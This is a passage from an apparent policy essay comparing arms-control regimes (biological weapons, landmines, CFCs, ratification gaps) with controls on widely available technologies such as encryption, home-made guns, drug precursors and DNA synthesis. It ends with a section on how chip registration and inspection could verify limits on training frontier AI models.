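CBW Events nevertheless considers the treaty a partial success, because biological weapons did not become as common as many people feared. The treaty may deserve less credit for this than it seems, because Britain and the United States gave up their weapons before it existed. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because commanders doubted they were useful. The Soviet government still wanted the weapons and expanded its programme after signing. The treaty may have discouraged other governments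 from starting programmes, but these are so easy to hide that the small number of known cases is weak evidence that it did.

### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The treaty has no permanent inspectors, so members report on their own stocks, and campaign groups check those reports in an annual survey, the Landmine Monitor. Anyone with a workshop can make a mine, and no scarce material limits production.

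Members of this treaty destroyed most of their mines, although by the conditions for control it should have achieved very little. Ninety-four countries have eliminated their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Of the 162 current members, 157 report having no stocks. Membership peaked in 2025 at 166 countries, 85 per cent of the world's total, according to the Landmine Monitor (2025).

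The largest military powers never joined the mine ban treaty. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, China and India among the 35 states outside it. American officials argued that they needed mines to defend South Korea. But for decades the United States behaved much like a member. It produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This could reflect the stigma the treaty attached to mines, or American forces may have had little need for them in the wars they were fighting.

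The first withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026), Finland in January 2026, and Poland on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Finland attributed its withdrawal to its defence needs in a worse security environment (Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). All five countries had joined after the treaty took effect, Finland and Poland only in 2012.

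A member cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine could not leave the treaty. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead, which the other members say the treaty does not allow. Ukraine has since made and used mines, including 3D-printed ones that drones can drop. The exit rule is therefore strictest for the governments with the strongest military reason to leave, and it gives members that fear a war an incentive to leave before it starts, as the five did.

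These events suggest that the ban depended partly on governments believing they could do without mines. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, and Lebanon joined in 2026 while caught up in a conflict. The treaty seems to have been enough to make governments give up mines they saw as somewhat useful, but it was not enough for five governments that had come to see mines as important to their survival.

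The withdrawals also do not fit well with a common distinction between types of arms control. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, separates agreements between rivals, which work like contracts, from universal agreements such as the mine ban, which set a standard of conduct for everyone. A state may sensibly leave a contract that its rival has broken, but leaving a universal treaty would often achieve little. The five governments treated a universal treaty like a contract with Russia, which had never joined and so had no obligations under it.

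A state that leaves the mine ban treaty can also acquire mines quickly. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) cites the latest Landmine Monitor as reporting that Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million mines, and that production could begin by the end of 2026, about ten months after Poland left the treaty. A state that leaves the NPT without an enrichment or reprocessing plant would need much longer to make its first bomb, giving other governments more time to persuade it to reconsider.

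### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Scientists proposed this mechanism in 1974 and reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing countries.

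Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. No weapons treaty has achieved anything close to this.

Relatively few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could also make the substitutes. Once they expected limits, a global rule was better for them than a national one, because it prevented foreign competitors from undercutting them with CFCs.

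Trade rules made it costly to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. Each country that joined shrank the market left to non-members, which increased the pressure on them to join. A fund created in 1990 pays the extra cost of converting factories in poor countries, so these countries did not have to choose between growth and compliance. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, donors paid to close its CFC plants, which stopped production in 2000.

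With a two-thirds vote, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the new limits bind every member. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, requires consensus for each new measure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use exports, also requires consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has impeded updates to its control lists.

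The treaty's most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. Nobody was supposed to be producing it for such uses after 2010. Researchers can estimate the world's emissions from air samples with a simple balance:

*E* = *B*/*τ* + Δ*B*

Here *E* is the amount emitted in a year, *B* is the amount in the atmosphere, *τ* is the gas's average lifetime, and Δ*B* is the change in *B* over the year. In round numbers, the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 with a lifetime of 50 years, so about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have emitted 50,000 tonnes. If the fall slows to 35,000 tonnes, emissions have risen to 65,000.

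In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that such a slowdown had begun after 2012. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so new production was the most likely explanation. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical. In 2019 another team used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 most of the excess emissions had disappeared.

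Scientists could detect CFC-11 by sampling the air, without access to factories or permission from China, and their measurements covered undeclared plants as well as declared ones. But the illegal production had lasted for several years before they published their findings, and investigators on the ground had to trace it to particular factories.

Some economists doubt that the treaty deserves all the credit. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts resembled what they would have done voluntarily, since rich countries had good reasons of their own to reduce CFCs. The US government estimated at the time that the benefits to the United States, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. The argument is plausible for rich countries' early cuts but less convincing for the later phase-out in poorer countries, which the fund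 paid for and the trade rules encouraged.

Weapons differ from CFCs mainly in what people want them for. People wanted CFCs for uses such as refrigeration, so substitutes that worked equally well removed most of the reason to cheat. A weapon is meant to do harm, and a substitute that does the same harm is another weapon. A secret CFC factory also gives its country no power over others, so they can discover it late and still correct the problem gradually. Ordinary use also releases CFCs into the atmosphere, where outsiders can measure them, while a stored nuclear warhead or vial of anthrax may leave no trace that outsiders can measure.

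### Signing and ratifying

Another possible measure of a treaty's strength is its ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified it. Ratification makes a treaty legally binding on a signatory. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines this gap using a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It reports gaps of 28 per cent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty.

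The researchers tested whether a treaty's design explains the gap. The gap had no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether the treaty had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suspect domestic politics matters more. The US Senate, for example, has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority.

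This is modest evidence that inspections do not deter signatories from ratifying. It comes from a two-day research exercise, and the number of verification mechanisms is a crude measure of how intrusive they are. The main limitation is that the gap leaves out governments that object to a treaty by not signing it. Every signatory of the Mine Ban Treaty has now ratified it, so the treaty's gap is zero, even though the United States, Russia, China and India never signed.

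The gap between signing and ratifying is also a poor guide to how members behave later. The biological weapons treaty has 187 members and four signatories that have not ratified it, a gap of about 2 per cent. Yet the Soviet Union ratified it while building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme.

### Scoring the cases

The table scores each case on the six conditions, with 2 for a condition that is largely met, 1 for partly met and 0 for largely unmet.

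| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Landmines | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chokepoint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distinguishable use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tolerable inspection | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared interest of leading powers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Result | Nine armed states; no bomb made under NPT safeguards | Declared stocks gone; repeated use | Huge Soviet violation; few known programmes since | 55 million mines destroyed; major powers outside, five exits | Nearly complete phase-out |

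The totals correctly rank CFCs first and are consistent with the Soviet violation of the biological weapons treaty, but they fit other evidence much less well. Landmines score only 3, yet most members of the landmine treaty gave them up and have complied for more than 20 years. If biological weapons' score of 1 were accurate, we would expect dozens of governments to have them, but there is no good evidence that they do.

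In both cases the conditions leave out how much governments want the weapon. They come mainly from models of rivals who would arm if they could get away with it, but many governments saw little use for landmines or biological weapons. Changes in demand also help to explain why the mine ban weakened when the conditions in the table had hardly changed. Mines were as easy to make in 2025 as in 2015, but Finland and Poland had become more afraid of Russia.

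Whether the chemical weapons treaty has done better than the nuclear one depends on the measure. No member of the chemical treaty still has a declared stockpile, while nine states have nuclear weapons. But governments have used chemical weapons repeatedly since the treaty took effect in 1997, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Deterrence and fear of escalation probably explain more of that difference in use than inspections do.

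Adding a seventh condition, that most governments can do without the technology, would improve the fit, but so would any condition chosen after seeing the results. The six existing conditions, each with three possible scores, already allow 729 (3⁶) combinations for only five cases.

The scores are open to dispute. If Kemp is right that nearly any state could build a simple centrifuge, the nuclear score for "few capable actors" would fall from 2 to 1. Iran's exclusion of inspectors after the strikes could lower the score for "tolerable inspection" by a point. Nuclear weapons would then tie with chemical weapons at 7. Adding up the scores also assumes that every condition matters equally, which nobody has shown.

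The cases are also not independent. The OPCW's designers modelled it on the IAEA, and the mine ban's prohibition on use "under any circumstances" came from the chemical treaty, as a speaker explains in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). Later negotiators could learn from earlier failures, so a newer treaty may work better for reasons unrelated to the technology it controls.

The chemical and biological weapons treaties come closest to a controlled comparison of inspection, because both ban a whole category of weapon and have nearly the same members, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. However, governments adopted the biological treaty during the Cold War and completed the chemical one after it, when Moscow was far more willing to admit foreign inspectors. Biological work is also harder to inspect, which is one reason the biological treaty has no inspectors. The difference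 in the treaties' records therefore cannot show how much inspectors would have helped the biological treaty.

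## Technologies that many individuals can obtain

Any workshop can make a landmine, but the landmine treaty still changed how most governments behave. It could do so because armies order mines in large numbers and answer to governments that can sign a treaty. Control is harder after diffusion, the spread of a capability from a few states or firms to many private actors.

### Why treaties lose their hold

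Treaties restrict individuals only through national laws, which some states enforce badly. The IAEA can monitor the world's enrichment plants because there are few of them, but no agency could inspect every garage where someone might use a dangerous technology.

Deterrence also weakens, because it requires an identifiable culprit with something to lose. A government has territory, trade and leaders who want to stay in power. An anonymous attacker, or one who expects to die, has little to fear from sanctions or retaliation. Where a single release or publication can do most of the possible harm, the outcome depends on the least responsible of many participants.

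In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) uses a thought experiment to apply this reasoning to an extreme case. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. The government could have closed physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with ruined cities and a police state, and his pessimistic version ends with civil wars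 fought with nuclear weapons.

His hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that, at present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. He also argues that people's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

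A dangerous technology can be fairly easy to use without meeting this standard. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions after one release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether such a technology exists, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

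### The arithmetic of many actors

If each of *n* actors has a chance *p* of misusing a technology in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| | Chance in one year | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine actors, each with a 0.1% yearly chance | 0.9% | 24% |
| A million actors, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance | 63% | Almost 100% |
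| The same million, with a control that stops 99% of attempts | 1% | 26% |

Each of the million actors is a thousand times less dangerous than each of the nine, but together they make an average of one attempt a year. A control that stops 99 per cent of those attempts would still leave roughly the same risk as nine actors with no control. To keep the 30-year risk to 1 per cent, the control would have to stop about 99.97 per cent of attempts.

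The assumption that attackers act independently matters because real attackers may copy one another. Suppose the million actors still average one attempt a year, but the attempts come in bursts of ten, about once a decade. Without controls, the yearly chance of any attack falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, although each year with attacks is much worse. With the control in place, the yearly risk stays close to 1 per cent, because bursts are rarer but each gives ten attackers a chance to get through.

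A control can also fail against every attacker at once. If one of them publishes a way past it, the yearly risk rises back towards 63 per cent until somebody fixes the flaw.

Uncertainty about people's motives can lower the estimate. For example, there might be a 90 per cent chance that nobody would ever misuse the technology, and a 10 per cent chance that each actor's yearly risk is ten in a million. Each actor's average yearly risk is still one in a million, but the 30-year risk with the control is about 9.5 per cent instead of 26 per cent, because there is probably nobody who would misuse the technology.

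Nobody knows the value of *p* for any of these technologies. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. That is a guess about what people want, and most of these people would lack the means to act. Still, the calculation shows why controls that work well against nine governments may be inadequate against a million people.

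### Encryption, guns and drug ingredients

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition during the Cold War, and still required a licence to export it in the early 1990s. American companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 binary digits. That allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, few enough that in 1995 a computer scientist in France found one by trial and error in about eight days.

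US export controls did not keep strong encryption from people who wanted it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers. By 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and his colleagues had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

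But the US export rules on encryption did affect companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreign customers a version with weaker encryption for years, and most of them probably never noticed. So the policy restrained ordinary users, who took whatever came with their software, much more than the criminals and foreign governments that worried American officials. A similar problem arises with any dangerous capability that people can copy as a file, including open-weight AI models. Encryption also protects bank accounts and private messages, so the failure of these controls brought large benefits. The case is evidence about whether governments can contain software, but we can learn little from it about how much harm follows when they cannot.

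The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to assess whether the weapons they export would be used for atrocities or other serious abuses. Control Arms' *Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes the campaign coalition's efforts to get governments to apply the treaty properly to parts and components, which its working groups discussed in 2026. But someone who makes a gun at home and keeps it there exports nothing, so only national law applies.

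National law has had mixed results. In 2013 an American group published plans for a 3D-printed plastic gun. The State Department had the files taken down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. In 2022 a man killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, with a home-made gun, even though Japan has some of the world's strictest gun laws. Japan still has very few gun deaths, probably because most people who might misuse a gun will not go to the trouble of making one. A country can regard that as success because each failure kills a few people at most, but the same rate of failure would be intolerable for a weapon that could destroy a city.

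American police found many more untraceable guns once companies began selling kits that buyers could finish at home. Police sent about 1,600 home-assembled guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. A 2022 rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, made sellers of many kits add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. The rule regulates the companies that make assembly easy, but a skilled machinist can still make a gun without their kits.

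Governments take a similar approach to illegal drugs. Under the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking, they monitor trade in precursors, the chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs. Most precursors have lawful uses, so governments license the companies that handle them and warn one another about shipments.

In 1995, American authorities shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and most of the other effects had largely faded within 18 months. Traffickers also adapted after China put all fentanyl-type drugs under control in 2019, increasingly shipping ingredients to Mexico and making fentanyl there.

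The record of controlling drug precursors may understate how well similar controls would work on weapons. Traffickers can use the income from millions of customers to find new suppliers, whereas a lone attacker has no such income and may give up after a few months of failure. On the other hand, drug control is held to a lower standard, because authorities can count halving the supply of a drug as progress even though plenty still gets through.

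### Suppliers, carriers and banks

When controls on precursors work, it is because many users depend on a few intermediary companies. These companies are easier to find than their customers, and they have licences and reputations to lose. A government can therefore deter them even when it cannot deter their customers.

Banks can be intermediaries of this kind. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the payments for medicines, fake luxury goods and software advertised in junk email. The messages came from millions of computers all over the world, but a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the goods. Persuading those banks to cut off payments was therefore easier than blocking the email. Cutting off payments works less well against an attacker who has no customers and buys little.

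Parcel carriers also handle much of the trade that governments want to check. According to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), DHL works in more than 220 countries and territories and checks shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. The newsletter gives no figures for what these checks have caught. The checks are likely to work best against known smugglers, since a first-time buyer will not be on a list.

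Companies that make DNA to order may be the most important intermediaries in biology. A researcher sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Since 2009 a group of leading suppliers has agreed to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and to check who the customer is. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a 2025 executive order required the rules to be revised.

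Screening has serious gaps. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. Even if each supplier independently refused such orders 95 per cent of the time, the chance of all 38 refusing would be 0.95³⁸, or about 14 per cent, so a buyer who tried them all would probably succeed.

If suppliers reported every refusal straight to the police, the buyer could not safely move on to a more careless company after being refused. The buyer's chance of success would then be only 5 per cent, the chance at the first supplier. But honest scientists also order sequences that look dangerous, so the police would have to sort through many false alarms.

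Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make all custom DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. That would preserve a point of control that would otherwise probably weaken as the machines improve.

No publicly known attack has used DNA made to order, but this is poor evidence that screening works. If the chance of such an attack without screening were 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of seeing none in 25 years. The record would look the same if screening had stopped several plots, if nobody had tried, or if those who tried had failed for lack of skill. Records of arrests and refused orders would be better evidence, but police and companies seldom publish them.

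### Making governments police their own citizens

Resolution 1540 is the main international attempt to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after A. Q. Khan admitted running his smuggling network. Chatham House explains that the Council first declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace, which allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The rules therefore apply to every state, including those that never joined the relevant treaties.

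The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to help private actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and requires states to outlaw private efforts to obtain them. States must also secure dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. They must regulate brokers, finance and transport, and check who will finally use the goods.

Passing Resolution 1540 through the Security Council was faster than negotiating a treaty, but it excluded most of the governments that would have to carry out the rules. *Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the five permanent members discussed an American draft for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members or the public.

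By August 2025, 185 governments had at least filed a first report on what they were doing, and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The committee oversees the resolution and has a mandate until November 2032, but its group of experts had unfilled posts.

Reports and laws do not show how well a government enforces its rules, and many governments do not even have the laws. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control legislation, according to UNODA's newsletter. Worldwide, the share of possible measures on record was 61 per cent for nuclear weapons, 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons, according to figures cited by the support unit for the biological weapons treaty, BWC ISU (2022). Coverage is therefore lowest for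 biological weapons, which a small group could most easily spread without an industrial plant.

The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls but does not define them, and the committee has no inspectors. The committee mainly collects information and matches governments that need help with those that offer it. By June 2025 it had recorded 33 requests for help from 24 states. It can do little about a government that passes the right laws and then ignores them. The resolution has probably made it harder for smugglers to find a country where their trade is legal, but no one can tell from the paperwork how many smugglers it has stopped.

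### Aum Shinrikyo and the need for skill

The history of terrorism gives some reason to doubt that the spread of dangerous technologies leads quickly to disaster. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of followers, trained scientists and a lot of money. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons to kill on a huge scale.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. The sect released what it hoped was anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, and no one is known to have died. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the programme the most extensive of its kind yet discovered outside a government.

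The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. The sect used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and to attack the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports that 13 people eventually died in the Tokyo attack and more than 5,500 were injured. The sect had planned to do far more harm, but the factory it built to produce sarin by the tonne never worked as intended.

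In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied these difficulties with the help of former insiders. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, thinks practical skill was a bigger obstacle in biology than in chemistry. He said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Such skill spreads more slowly than written instructions because people learn it by practising, usually alongside someone who already has it. Libya had a similar problem with its nuclear programme when it bought equipment and blueprints but could not use them.

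If skill is the main barrier, far fewer people can make a weapon than can read about one. In the arithmetic above, *n* might be a few thousand instead of a million, and many of those people would have careers and colleagues that made an attack less likely and easier to notice.

This barrier does not stop people who already have the skill. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at a US army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. He had died before he could be tried, so no court has tested the evidence.

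Bleek finds that repeated setbacks did not discourage Aum either. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65 per cent. Aum's attempts were not independent, since the same people could repeat the same mistakes, but a group left alone may eventually learn. The Japanese police had suspected the sect of earlier crimes, but did not carry out their main raids on it until two days after the Tokyo attack.

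NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that there are very few cases from which to judge the risk of bioterrorism. Aum's failure shows that money and scientists are not always enough to make an effective biological weapon. It is unclear how long this will remain true, because better equipment and commercial services can replace skills that people once had to learn. Bostrom expects some dangerous technologies to go through several years in which only specialists can use them. Governments could use that time to screen those specialists and prepare for wider access.

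### Universal surveillance and its critics

Bostrom thinks that if a technology let ordinary people destroy a city, the only general solution would be to catch attackers while they were still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would watch for suspicious activity and alert human officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global output.

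Surveillance within some countries would not be enough if an attacker could work in another. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to compel every state to take part, which could come from an international institution or a single dominant power. He also argues that states that wait for a clear threat could act too late. A laboratory might publish a discovery one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

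He does not conclude that the world should build one. He acknowledges that it could help a dictator crush opposition, make people afraid to express unusual opinions, and leave no refuge if a world government fell into the wrong hands. A system kept on standby would carry some of the same risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the data.

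Surveillance would also produce many false alarms. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, there are about 8,000 among 8 billion people. A system that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag 8 million of them, about 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000. Human officers could clear many of the people flagged, but they would also make mistakes.

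International politics may be the greater obstacle. The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors in 1946, and Iran has excluded them from its bombed enrichment sites since 2025. Governments that refuse to open a few buildings are unlikely to let a foreign authority decide how they monitor their entire population. A dominant power might force them to, but trying could start the kind of war the system was meant to prevent.

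In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns that surveillance could lead more people to want to destroy civilisation. He suspects that totalitarian rule radicalises many of them, and proposes programmes to draw people away from extremist movements. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. Because the example is fictional, it is not evidence of how often oppression radicalises people in this way.

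Bostrom doubts that such programmes would help much, because they could not reach everyone. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next one will be. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to many thousands. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the number of would-be attackers makes a difference only in a narrow range of cases. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six.

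The same calculation weakens Ćirković's warning, because doubling the residual would add only a similarly small amount to the risk. But the calculation applies to technologies about which we know almost nothing. Where other controls already stop most attacks, as in the third row of the table, halving the number of attempts would roughly halve the yearly risk, so persuading people not to attack would be well worth the effort.

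Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can steer away from the dangerous ones. This would give more warning than waiting for a discovery. But like Szilard in the thought experiment, the researchers would have to describe the dangers to someone, and a detailed list would also be useful to an attacker.

### Defence and resilience

Another approach is to make attacks do less harm. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For biology, he suggests better monitoring of disease outbreaks, stronger public health services and better air filters.

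Even imperfect protection can stop an outbreak of a contagious disease. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others. If vaccines and cleaner air prevent 60 per cent of those infections, each person infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. One initial case then leads to an average of about five cases in total, including the first, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

These defences work without anyone identifying the attacker or reading private messages. They also protect against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so governments have reason to pay for them even if there is never an attack. A country can begin without waiting for a treaty, although it gains more if its neighbours do the same. Defenders can also benefit when a technology spreads. Once strong encryption was freely available, banks and shops around the world could use it to protect their customers.

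However, some weapons may always be much easier to use than to defend against. Air filters would do nothing against a bomb made from glass and a battery. People could spread out from the cities to limit the damage, as they do in Bostrom's story, but they would lose much of what they were trying to protect.

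## Advanced AI while it depends on large data centres

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies train such a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The computing hardware and operations needed for this are called compute. The largest models need so much compute that few organisations can afford to train one, so for now frontier AI is more like uranium enrichment than home-made guns. Proposals for nuclear-style control of AI depend on that similarity.

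### Few companies and scarce chips

A training run of *C* operations needs roughly

*n* = *C* / (*r* × *u* × *t*)

chips. Here *r* is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, *u* is the share of that capacity that does useful work, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work at 40 per cent of capacity, a run of that size takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

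A site that size is hard to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require their owners to keep usage logs. But a run a hundred times smaller needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses. Visibility therefore helps only if the dangerous models are the ones that need the most compute.

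Colin Kahl estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

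Frontier AI therefore largely meets two of the six conditions, few capable actors and a chokepoint. However, the chokepoint comes from an engineering lead, and competitors can catch up. Every country that wants highly enriched uranium has to separate isotopes, but China would not need ASML or TSMC if its own companies could match their technology. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, which gives China a strong reason to try.

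### Treating chips like fissile material

Baker reviewed nuclear inspections and asked in 2023 whether similar methods could verify limits on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. Sastry and colleagues developed the idea in 2024. According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they argued that governments can control hardware more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects with few suppliers.

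Under such a scheme, chip makers would register the serial number and buyer of every advanced AI chip, and owners would report each sale, move and breakdown. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. But if a country had five million chips and 1 per cent went missing, those 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. An owner might report missing chips as broken, so inspectors would also need to see the broken ones.

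Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the registered chips were there, and would then check what the chips had computed. Baker points to a method for this second check that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model parameters held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data and saved copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. They would then repeat short stretches of the run to check that the record produces that model.

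Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, as they do with containers in a nuclear store. If an undeclared run uses 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run.

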